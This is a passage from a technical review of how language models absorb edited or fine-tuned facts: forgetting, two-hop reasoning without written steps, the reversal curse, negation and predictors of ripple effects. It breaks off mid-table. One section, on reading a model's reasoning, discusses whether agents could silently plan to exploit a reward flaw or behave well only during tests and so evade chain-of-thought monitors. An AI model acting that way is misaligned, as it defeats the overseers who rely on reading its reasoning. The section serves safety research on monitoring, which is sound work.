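Fine-tuning can cause a milder kind of damage, in which the old facts move together and keep their arrangement. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain it with a simplified memory in which the key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·eᵢ.

Here μ is the part that all facts share, eᵢ is the part specific to fact i, and α sets how much the facts share. When training on new facts begins, the hidden state of every old fact moves at a rate of about −α·δ̄, where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. This shared shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones, but R would stay near zero, at least before the network rescales the states. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do lasting harm.

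To test this in a pretrained model, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of CounterFact facts it already knew. Recall of the known facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The training never repeated the known facts, so those that recovered must have survived the collapse. When the team instead trained the model on real products and their manufacturers, recall did not recover by itself. In both cases, deleting the largest singular component of each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while deleting a random component of the same size had no effect. The same test could show whether the neighbouring facts that Shi's fine-tuned models lost were erased or only hidden.

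### Too little and too much change from one update

In ROME, how much of an edit reaches a question depends on how closely the question's key resembles Lena Hart's, not on whether the answer depends on her citizenship. This limits propagation and also damages unrelated facts. In the two-dimensional example, the *Salt Road* question received only 10 per cent of the change. If another Italian, Lena Hartmann, has a key with a cosine of 0.6 to Lena Hart's, the question about Hartmann's citizenship receives 60 per cent of the change, although its answer should stay the same. An edit six times as strong would give the *Salt Road* question the 60 per cent it needs, but the Hartmann question would then receive 360 per cent.

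Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found signs that edits do more damage to facts the model represents similarly to the edited ones. They measured how 200 MEMIT edits changed perplexity on other facts. When they sorted these facts by their links in a database of triples, perplexity fell by 0.7 on direct neighbours of the edited facts and rose by 2.6 on facts with no connection to them. When they sorted by similarity of the model's representations, perplexity rose by 1.2 on the nearest facts and fell by 0.8 on unconnected ones. ROME showed no clear pattern, because 200 edits raised perplexity by about 200 everywhere.

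Strengthening an edit therefore tends to help the new fact propagate but damage other facts. In He and colleagues' work, using six copies of a fact improved two-hop accuracy but ruined specificity. Protecting existing knowledge has the opposite effect. If AlphaEdit protects the key for *Salt Road*, the novel's other facts stay intact, but the edited layer can't pass on the author's new citizenship.

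## Why can two newly learned facts not be combined?

Most of the experiments so far changed one fact and relied on older knowledge for the rest of the chain. Models do even worse when both facts are new. After Dai and colleagues had inserted 1,000 facts, no model answered more than 18 per cent of the chaining questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues ran four experiments to find out when a model can combine two facts without writing out the step between them. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

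| How the model learned the two facts | Two-hop questions answered without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both by fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| The same, with each fact forced into suitable layers | Close to chance level |
| The same, with an extra loss on the bridge entity | No improvement |
| Both by fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both from the prompt, without fine-tuning | Above chance |
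| First hop by fine-tuning, second hop from pretraining | About 20 per cent |

### Two facts from separate documents

The first experiment uses 693 invented chains about couples and birthplaces. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 chains, the training data contains both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps, to train the model to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, it contains only the two facts, and the two-hop questions serve as the test. With 30 wordings of each item, there are 68,580 question-answer pairs.

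Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Accuracy could miss a slight tendency towards the right answer, so for the two open-weight models the researchers also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

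This failure is more severe than the one Dai and colleagues found. But their models made 30 to 50 passes over the facts, compared with one pass over the 30 wordings here, and real proteins and drugs may be easier to guess than invented cities. Models can therefore combine two inserted facts, but only rarely.

### Putting the facts in the right layers

Fine-tuning might have stored the second-hop fact in an earlier layer than the first-hop fact, so the forward pass reaches it too early to use it. If fine-tuning placed facts in layers at random, about half of the chains would be in a workable order, so a wrong order alone couldn't reduce accuracy to chance. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the first-hop facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts, then all layers on the two-hop questions, and went through these stages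 twice. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance level.

Which layers are trained matters when one of the facts comes from pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught OLMo-7B which cities some invented people live in, then asked it for the language spoken in each person's city. They counted how many wrong answers the model ranked above the right one. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average was 0. When they froze the first 24 of the 32 layers, the model still learned where everyone lived, but the average rose to 6.5, not far below the 9.25 of a model that had never seen the facts. Freezing the last eight layers did almost no harm. When the new fact was the second hop, the pattern reversed. Storing the new fact in suitable layers therefore helps, but Balesni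 and colleagues' result suggests that this isn't enough when both facts are new.

### Training the bridge directly

Balesni and colleagues also added a loss that pushes the model to represent the bridge entity:

L = L_LM + c·L_aux.

L_LM is the usual loss, and c is a small weight. L_aux depends on h, the hidden state after layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version of L_aux is low when the logit lens gives "Hay" a high probability. The other is low when h points in the same direction as the input embedding of "Hay".

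Neither version raised accuracy. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions. The model had apparently memorised which person to represent in each training question rather than learning to work out the bridge, so this experiment can't show whether a well-formed bridge would have helped. But both losses also failed when Shi applied them to edits whose second hop the model already knew, so the target chosen for the hidden state seems to be part of the problem.

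### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The third experiment changes only how the facts reach the model. In one version, both facts of a chain appear in the same training document, with the marriage stated before the birthplace. In the other, the model is not fine-tuned, and the prompt contains both facts along with those of ten other chains, in random order. In both versions, Llama 3 answered some of the questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

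The two successes probably have different causes. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both directly. When they share a training document, "Showing" comes soon after "Russ", so the model learns to predict Showing from Russ's name and can answer without using Hay as an intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation, which makes the shared-document result weak evidence for two-step reasoning.

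Their tests with distracting text are consistent with a direct association. Sentences about how tall Russ and Hay are and how often they go climbing did little harm. Placing facts about three other couples between the two relevant sentences lowered accuracy, and facts about ten couples reduced it to chance. Even with ten, the loss was slightly lower than on shuffled answers.

### One new fact and one old one

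In the fourth experiment, which uses semi-synthetic facts, only the first hop is new. Llama 3 scored about 20 per cent on average across 17 data sets and 63 kinds of question, with large differences between topics. If the model had combined every pair of facts it knew, it would have scored about 64 per cent.

Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence of latent reasoning, because the model could not have learned the combined facts from any text. The size of the effect is less certain, because when Shi repeated the test, Llama-3's score before any fine-tuning was about half its score after plain fine-tuning. About half of its successes after fine-tuning could therefore be guesses.

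### An output that has to serve as an input

Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that a state learned as an output may not work as an input, which could explain why a model fails to combine two new facts. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" produces a state that gives the word "Hay" a high score. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" starts instead from the word "Hay" in the text, and nothing in training makes the model's two representations of Hay alike.

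The hypothesis explains why writing out the steps helps, since it turns Hay back into a word in the input. It also fits the model's success when the two facts share a document, where the model can skip Hay.

It is less clear why a model can sometimes combine a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues point out that this should fail too if fine-tuning simply stored facts in a different form from pretraining, and they leave the question open. One possibility is that pretraining has already led the model to represent a real bridge entity, such as the programming language Scala, similarly whether it is the object of one fact or the subject of the next, whereas the fictional Hay appeared in only a few kinds of training sentence.

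But an unfamiliar bridge can't be the only obstacle. In Dai and colleagues' biomedical questions, the bridge was often a real protein, and the models still failed most of the questions when both facts were new. The new second-hop fact seems to be an obstacle too.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces this problem in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The model trains on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities, and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of those facts. The facts used in the questions are called practised here, and the other 5 per cent, which the model sees only singly, are called unpractised.

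After long training, the model correctly answered questions that combined practised facts in new ways. It also answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when only the second hop was practised. When the second hop was unpractised, accuracy stayed near zero, even though the model knew the fact. Balesni and colleagues' test chains are like the hardest case here, because both of their facts appear in training only on their own.

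The lower layers identify the person who links the two facts, as the researchers showed by swapping bridge states after layer 5. If Hay is both Russ's spouse and Tom's sister, the trained model can still answer a question about Russ's spouse when its bridge state is replaced with the one it forms for Tom's sister. Swaps with states from practised facts began to succeed first, at about the time when accuracy on new combinations of practised facts rose. Swaps with states from unpractised facts succeeded later, as accuracy rose on questions with an unpractised first hop. Replacing the bridge state with noise made the model fail, so the model depends on this state.

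That leaves the upper layers. The researchers collected the hidden state at the relation token after layer ℓ and at the end of the network, and looked for one matrix W that turns the former into the latter:

h_final ≈ W·h_ℓ.

For single facts, this worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, even on facts not used to find W. By then the lower layers have computed the answer, and the upper layers only translate it into an output word. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was clearly worse because the model still has to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

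Unlike the linear fit alone, an experiment that blocked attention shows which layers look up the fact. For single facts, blocking the relation token's attention to the entity in lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. For two-hop questions, blocking the second relation's attention to the bridge in lower layers hardly mattered, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy almost to zero.

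Together these tests explain the asymmetry. When the model learns a single fact from text, the lower layers learn to look it up and the upper layers learn to pass on the result. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must do the second lookup, which they have learned to do only for practised facts.

This explains why accuracy rose when the researchers trained the upper layers on pairs of hidden states. They fed the states from layer 5 into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 on the unpractised facts, without any two-hop questions about those facts. This extra training took 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training.

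### Running the same layers twice

A looped network removes the need for this extra training. The researchers gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so the hidden states go through one block of layers twice. The block can use whatever it has learned about looking up facts on both passes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for questions in ordinary language, built from facts in Wikidata.

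| First hop | Second hop | Standard | Looped | Looped, ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Practised | Unpractised | almost 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | almost 0 | 84 | 66 |

The paper's appendix gives lower scores for the looped model, about 80 per cent with an unpractised first hop and 60 per cent with two unpractised facts, so the exact values are uncertain. The scores are still far above zero when the second hop is unpractised.

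Sharing weights works only if the state that enters the second pass resembles an ordinary input, and looped training seems to produce this resemblance. In the looped model, the bridge state after layer 5, the first layer of the second pass, had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state after layer 1 when the text names the same entity. In the standard model, the similarity was about zero.

Two variants without shared weights help to separate these requirements. In the first, the researchers also trained the upper four layers on all single facts, feeding the entities' input embeddings directly into layer 5. Accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent when only the first hop was practised, so the upper layers could now look up the second fact. But accuracy fell to about 6 per cent when only the second hop was practised, apparently because the extra training disrupted the match between bridge states.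 In the second variant, the researchers instead taught the single facts to the lower and upper halves separately. Accuracy with only the second hop practised rose to 25 per cent, and accuracy on two unpractised facts rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Combining two new facts therefore seems to need both a bridge state in the right form and upper layers that can use it to look up the second fact.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a repair that doesn't require looping. They kept a standard eight-layer transformer and showed it each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that shifts the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. Accuracy on unpractised facts rose from near zero to perfect. It did not rise when only the unpractised facts appeared in the shifted format, and without any two-hop training questions the model failed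 on practised facts as well. Venuto and Venuto think the shared format lets the model apply what it has learned about practised facts to the others. It is unclear how this would carry over to large models, whose training text already mentions most entities at many different positions.

The pretrained models in Feng and colleagues' study also did better with a new second-hop fact than these small models did. OLMo-7B already knew that Tower Bridge is in London. After it learned who the mayor of London is, it could often name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge, ranking fewer than two wrong answers above the right one on average. The small models' near-zero scores probably understate what pretrained models can do, but they show where the difficulty arises.

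### Linking an entity to itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the same kind of identity examples as *Feature Resemblance*, in which the model is given a bridge entity b and must output b. They trained small transformers on these examples and on single facts from a to b and from b to c, but not on any two-hop questions. Models of three modern designs answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly in the simplest data set.

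This looks like a direct confirmation of the output-versus-input hypothesis, but the models may not have taken two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which each input token adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs. The answer then depends on whether the token a gives a high score to c, although no training example ever asks for c after a. In a stripped-down version, the scores look like this:

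| Input | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | x |
| b | 1 | 1 |

The facts require a to favour b and b to favour c, and the identity example requires b to favour b. Training leaves x free. But gradient descent in this network prefers tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is lower when the rows resemble each other. For this table it is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|),

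which is about 2.24 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1. The preference for similar rows therefore pulls x upwards, and a comes to predict c directly. Without the identity example, the score that b gives to itself is free as well. If both free scores are 0, the norm is already 2, the lowest possible value, so nothing pulls x up. The full proof includes further constraints. It shows that the network answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity examples and fails without them.

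A direct link from a to c is a shortcut, and it should work less well when each subject belongs to several chains. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of first-hop relations from one to nine. Smaller initial weights or a stronger penalty on large weights recovered much of the loss, and the hidden states for the first-hop description then moved closer to those for b, as genuine chaining would require. In Venuto and Venuto's data, which has 20 relations, identity examples without two-hop questions produced no success.

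Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that leave out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel, rather than its author, was born. Where the models had learned to answer the full question, the right city had also become more likely after the shortened prompt. The models could have linked the novel directly to the city, but they might also have guessed that the question was about the author and taken both steps. The experiment can't easily distinguish these explanations.

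### Facts before their implications

A model must also have learned how to get from a stored fact to its consequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that it learns this in pretraining, when it meets an implication of a fact already stored in its weights. It can then lower its loss by retrieving the fact and working out the implication, whereas it can only memorise an implication that comes before the fact. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and paired each city with an animal. If Tokyo is paired with the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on such facts and implications in different orders, then taught it "dax" facts about new people. The model learned the training sentences in every case, but it inferred the new "wug" facts much better if it had seen the facts before their implications, or mixed with them, than if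 it had seen all the implications first. Feng and colleagues also took the weight change from the stage in which the model learned the implications and added it to a copy that had learned different facts. The average number of wrong answers ranked above the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. Balesni and colleagues also mixed facts with two-hop questions, so the order of training doesn't explain their failure. A more likely reason for the different results is that Feng and colleagues used the same cities and animals throughout, so the model had always practised the second hop.

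### What the failure says about reading a model's reasoning

Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions because they bear on AI safety. Many researchers hope to oversee AI agents by reading their chain of thought. Such oversight works best if a model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down. If models were unable to combine even two facts silently, a harmful plan with many steps would presumably have to appear in the text, where a monitor could catch it.

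Balesni and colleagues warn against taking the first experiment alone as support for that hope, since the same models succeed when the facts share a document or a prompt, or when one fact comes from pretraining. A failure may result from an artificial set-up that has little in common with how companies train their strongest models. The researchers also warn that a model that answers two-hop questions about real people may have memorised the answers, so its success doesn't prove that it can reason silently in general.

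They also doubt that trivia questions are a good model of dangerous reasoning. An agent working out how to exploit a flaw in its reward, or how to behave well only during a test, may have most of the relevant facts in its context. Models are far better at silently combining facts in context than facts from separate training documents. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are also better at chaining facts from memory.

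For these reasons, Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly. An agent attempts complete tasks, some of them harmful, while another model monitors its chain of thought, and researchers measure how often the monitor notices the harmful ones.

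## Why do reversed and logically implied facts fail as well?

A late or badly formed bridge state can explain why a model doesn't get from Lena Hart to the Japanese emperor, but models also get many consequences wrong that involve no bridge entity. A model may learn "A is B" but fail when the question starts from B. It may learn that Prince has a new sibling but not that Prince is that person's sibling. Failures like this contribute to the low logical-generalisation scores on RippleEdits. A model may also give the new answer even when the question contains "not".

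### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described the first of these failures in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact had 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

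| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reversed order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters. The reversed fact did not become even slightly more likely. In 12 runs with four model sizes, statistical tests found no difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name. But models could reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt.

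GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. When asked about 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, but when asked about those same parents, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. More text alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare.

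### What one training sentence changes

A model reduced to a single matrix W shows why. Suppose it knows three names, Russ, Hay and Tom, and each column of W holds the scores of the three possible answers after one of those names. All scores start at zero, so every answer has a probability of one third. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" with step size η changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(y − p)xᵀ.

Here x is the input vector for Russ, with a 1 in Russ's place and zeros elsewhere, y is the same kind of vector for the right answer, Hay, and p holds the current probabilities. With η = 1, one step gives these values:

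| Answer | Score after "Russ" | Probability after "Russ" | Score after "Hay" | Probability after "Hay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Hay | +0.67 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tom | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.33 |

Only the column for Russ has changed. More training on the sentence pushes the probability of Hay after "Russ" towards 1, but the model still can't name Hay's spouse.

In a real network, the vectors for different names overlap. The update therefore changes the output for a question with input vector q by ΔW·q = η(y − p)(x·q), which has the same form as ROME's. If x·q is 0.3, the question about Hay's spouse receives 30 per cent of the change. This raises the score of Hay instead of Russ, so the overlap makes the wrong answer more likely.

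Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in a full transformer. The training step may add information about Hay to the model's representation of Russ. Adding information about Russ to the representation of Hay would be just as useful, but the loss on this sentence depends only on predicting Hay from Russ.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer trained on a fact in one direction does not learn the reverse, and attributes this to an asymmetry in the weights. Jeon, Shin and colleagues summarise the result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). The probability of the trained answer approaches one, while the probability of the reversed answer never rises above that of a random guess.

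### Training that makes the model predict the first entity

If this explanation is right, reversal should succeed when training requires the model to predict A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on most facts in both directions and held out the reverse of the rest. With ordinary next-token training, reversal accuracy stayed near zero, including for Gemma-3 4B, the newest model in the study.

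They then tried two kinds of training with hidden words. In the first, BERT-style models fill gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides. The second keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy with gaps before the complete sentence.

| Data | BERT-style training | Next-token training with gaps | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, small models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
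| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column supports the weight-update explanation, since both methods failed completely when training never required the model to predict A. It also means the successful models had practised something close to the test, as filling the gap in "___ is B" requires predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues add that practice with a gap at the start of a sentence can help with a gap at the end, because in many transformers a word's position affects how much attention it gets but not what information attention takes from it.

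The repaired models appear to store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states that produce the answers to "A is ..." and "B is ...", and found them far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to tell whether a step from one fact to another led to its reverse or to some other fact. Depending on the training method, the classifier could not separate reversals either from unrelated facts or from other facts about the same entity. A nonlinear link could still exist, but if the two directions are stored separately, editing one would leave the other unchanged.

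Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to reverse about half of 100 invented marriages without showing it any reversed sentences. They added identity examples, the kind of data that helped small models chain facts. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, but "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect. The first sentence trains the model to predict Alice from a description of her husband, which is close to the reversed fact. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when each name was a single token but about 10 per cent when each was three tokens, so the method may be hard to apply to ordinary names.

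### Why don't models learn the rule?

A missing training signal explains why one sentence doesn't teach its own reverse, but not why a model that has seen thousands of reversed pairs fails to learn the general rule and apply it to a new fact. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute this failure to generalise to a weakness in binding, the ability to recognise that different pieces of information concern the same thing.

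They trained transformers on pairs of opposite relations and gave each entity its own vector instead of a name. After learning one direction of a new fact, these models usually ranked the right answer to the reversed question at or near the top, with a mean 1/rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They then gave the entities two-token names, with each token shared by ten entities, much as people share first names and surnames. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0.0 per cent in every variant of the standard model.

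Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is inconsistency, meaning that the model represents Hay differently as an input and as an output. Balesni and colleagues suspected the same mismatch when models failed to combine two new facts. Reversal and two-hop questions may therefore share a cause, even though only two-hop questions have a bridge entity.

The second cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity alters another. Suppose the model is learning about two people, represented by the vectors a and b, and that their names produce activations α and β in the layer below. If L is the loss, a training step changes a by

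Δa = −η‖α‖²·∂L/∂a − η(α·β)·∂L/∂b.

The first term moves a in the direction that lowers the loss. The second moves a in the direction required for b, by an amount that depends on how much the two names' activations overlap.

To test the role of inconsistency, the researchers trained a model to predict an entity's internal representation instead of its name. The model could then reverse many facts, but its accuracy declined as more entities shared each token, and was close to zero in some deeper models when 20 entities shared each one. Adding a memory layer that keeps similar names apart improved the results considerably. The same layer didn't help a standard model, whose representations were still inconsistent, so removing entanglement alone was not enough. However, both fixes required knowing in advance where the model represents an entity, and the experiments used artificial names.

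Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) connect reversal to editing in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained models with about 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families, but for half the families they left out who was whose father or mother. The models could not infer the missing facts when trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With more weight decay, some models inferred nearly all of them, but others trained with the same settings still failed.

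In a model that succeeded at reversal, the researchers could express each relation as a matrix M. If s and o are the hidden states for two people, the product sᵀMo is close to 1 when the relation holds between them and close to 0 when it doesn't. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transposed matrix gives the reversed relation. This test picked the right relative in more than 95 per cent of cases in the middle layers, against a chance level of one third. In a model that had failed at reversal, accuracy stayed low.

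Edits spread to reversed and implied facts only in models with this structure. The other models kept the old consequences even when the direct edit succeeded. How well an edit propagates therefore depends partly on the state of the model before the edit, not only on the editing method. But this structure is much easier to learn from a closed world of ten-person families than from ordinary text.

### Symmetric relations

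Parent and child are inverse relations, with a different word for each direction. A symmetric relation such as "sibling" or "borders" uses the same word for both. The weight update gives no reason to expect that this makes the relation easier to reverse, since the spouse relation between Russ and Hay is also symmetric.

Even pretrained models can recognise a fact more reliably in one direction than the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested whether OLMo2-32B recognised true statements about couples in which one partner appeared much more often in the training text. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the better-known partner first and 59 per cent with the order reversed. The difference was not significant when both partners were well known. For siblings, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 84 and 80 per cent.

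Models may also fail to distinguish symmetric relations from one-way ones. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) uses Wikidata to test whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, with symmetric relations such as "borders" and one-way relations such as "parent of". Language models scored near chance. So a model might store a fact perfectly and still not infer its symmetric counterpart.

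### Negation

An edited model should not give the new answer to a question that rules it out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, inserted facts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence with "is not". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer after 2,000 edits from each data set.

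| Data set | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

How these methods store a fact explains much of this. Since attention can't use later tokens, the hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layers therefore receive the same key and give the same output in both cases. Only later computation can take "not" into account, and the search for the new value never penalised the answer "English" after "not".

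Liu and colleagues also used MEMIT to insert negated statements, such as that a person's language is *not* English. In 81.5 per cent of Multi-CounterFact cases, the edited model still completed the sentence without "not" using the object that the edit had ruled out. On the same data set, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new object for 93.4 per cent of the edits, but when asked to check the inserted statements, it judged only 37.3 per cent of them true.

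Their conclusion that the methods collapse on all four data sets overstates the result for Wiki-CounterFact, where the models rarely gave the new object after "is not". Their main comparison also leaves out the unedited models. Those models may also tend to complete "is not" with "French", so some of the failure could be a general weakness with negation.

### Predicting which answers will change

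Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a single measure that predicts whether a change will reach a related fact. Their measure, GradSim, compares the weights on which two facts depend. If q_x and a_x are the question and answer for one fact, and q_y and a_y those for the other, then

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

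Each gradient ∇P lists, for every weight, how much the probability of an answer would change if that weight increased slightly. A cosine near 1 means both answers depend on the weights in nearly the same proportions.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) for Lena Hart's citizenship, (0.4, 0.3) for her passport and (0.4, −0.3) for her birth year. A small training step on the citizenship changes the weights by a tenth of the citizenship gradient, or (0.03, 0.04).

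| Fact | GradSim with the citizenship | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.025 |
| Passport | 0.96 | 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.024 |
| Birth year | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0 |

For Russ and Hay, GradSim is exactly zero, because one direction depends only on the column for Russ and the other only on the column for Hay.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with the results on RippleEdits. The highest correlation was 0.85. The cases formed two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and failed edits, so the correlation may be less informative about differences within each group. They found no significant correlation for facts that should not change.

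Three kinds of failure show the limits of the measure:

- After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between the plain and the negated statement was very high.
- Asked what language he speaks, the models often said "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer had a much higher GradSim with the edit than the right one. Shi's fine-tuned models made the same kind of mistake.
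- In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, edits made in one language had little effect on questions in the other, and GradSim was close to zero.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to low GradSim, but only the last fits that description. In the first two, high similarity led the model to give the new object as the answer to questions where it was wrong. GradSim therefore predicts how strongly an edit affects an answer, not whether the effect is logically correct.

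The measure doesn't explain the failure either. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Showing a cause would require making two facts share more weights and checking whether the model then handles the consequences better. The measure also leaves open why related facts depend on different weights. The weight update supplies a reason for reversed facts, but the low value between Chinese and English mostly restates the problem.

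### Similar hidden states

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found a simpler predictor, CLaRE, which needs no gradients. It is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two facts. Each state is taken at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recall. The researchers call the overlap that CLaRE measures entanglement.

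They tested it on 1,000 pairs of facts, one edited and one not, with five locate-then-edit methods and three models. For each pair, they measured how far the edit shifted the log probability of the unedited fact's answer, in either direction. The rank correlation with this shift was 0.70 to 0.85 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.60 for GradSim. For the shift in the model's whole output, CLaRE reached 0.80 to 0.92. A layer-by-layer analysis of apparently the same pairs gives CLaRE only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, still well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47.

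Baser and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, but for these editors ROME's formula suggests a mechanism. The keys come from hidden states at the subject's name, so facts with similar states should receive similar changes. This would explain how much a fact changes, but not whether the change is correct. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427, and very few of those can depend on her citizenship.

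## Does richer training text make an inserted fact usable?

In most of the experiments so far, the model learned a new fact from one sentence and a few rewordings of it. Well-known facts appear in far more varied text during pretraining, so several groups have tried teaching new facts with more varied text too.

Varied text can improve a model's answers by helping it propagate the new fact or by stating the consequences directly. If the training text names Naruhito as the head of state of Lena Hart's country, a model that later answers "Naruhito" may only be recalling that sentence. If the text never mentions him, a model that gives the same answer must have combined the new fact with what it already knew about Japan. High scores are therefore weak evidence of propagation unless the tested answers were missing from the training text.

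### Text that refers to a fact without stating it

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught pretrained models the capitals of 20 invented countries and the animal each capital is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. Their Narrative text states each fact in ten different ways. Their Referencing text implies each fact without stating it. One kind of passage assigns a colour to each of four cities, with Copperton assigned green, and ends by saying that the capital of Andoria is green. The other passages are multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. The colours, letters and wrong cities are random.

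The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without chain of thought. An example of a comparison question is which of two cities' famous animals runs faster.

| Model | Training text | Direct | Reversed | Comparison | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
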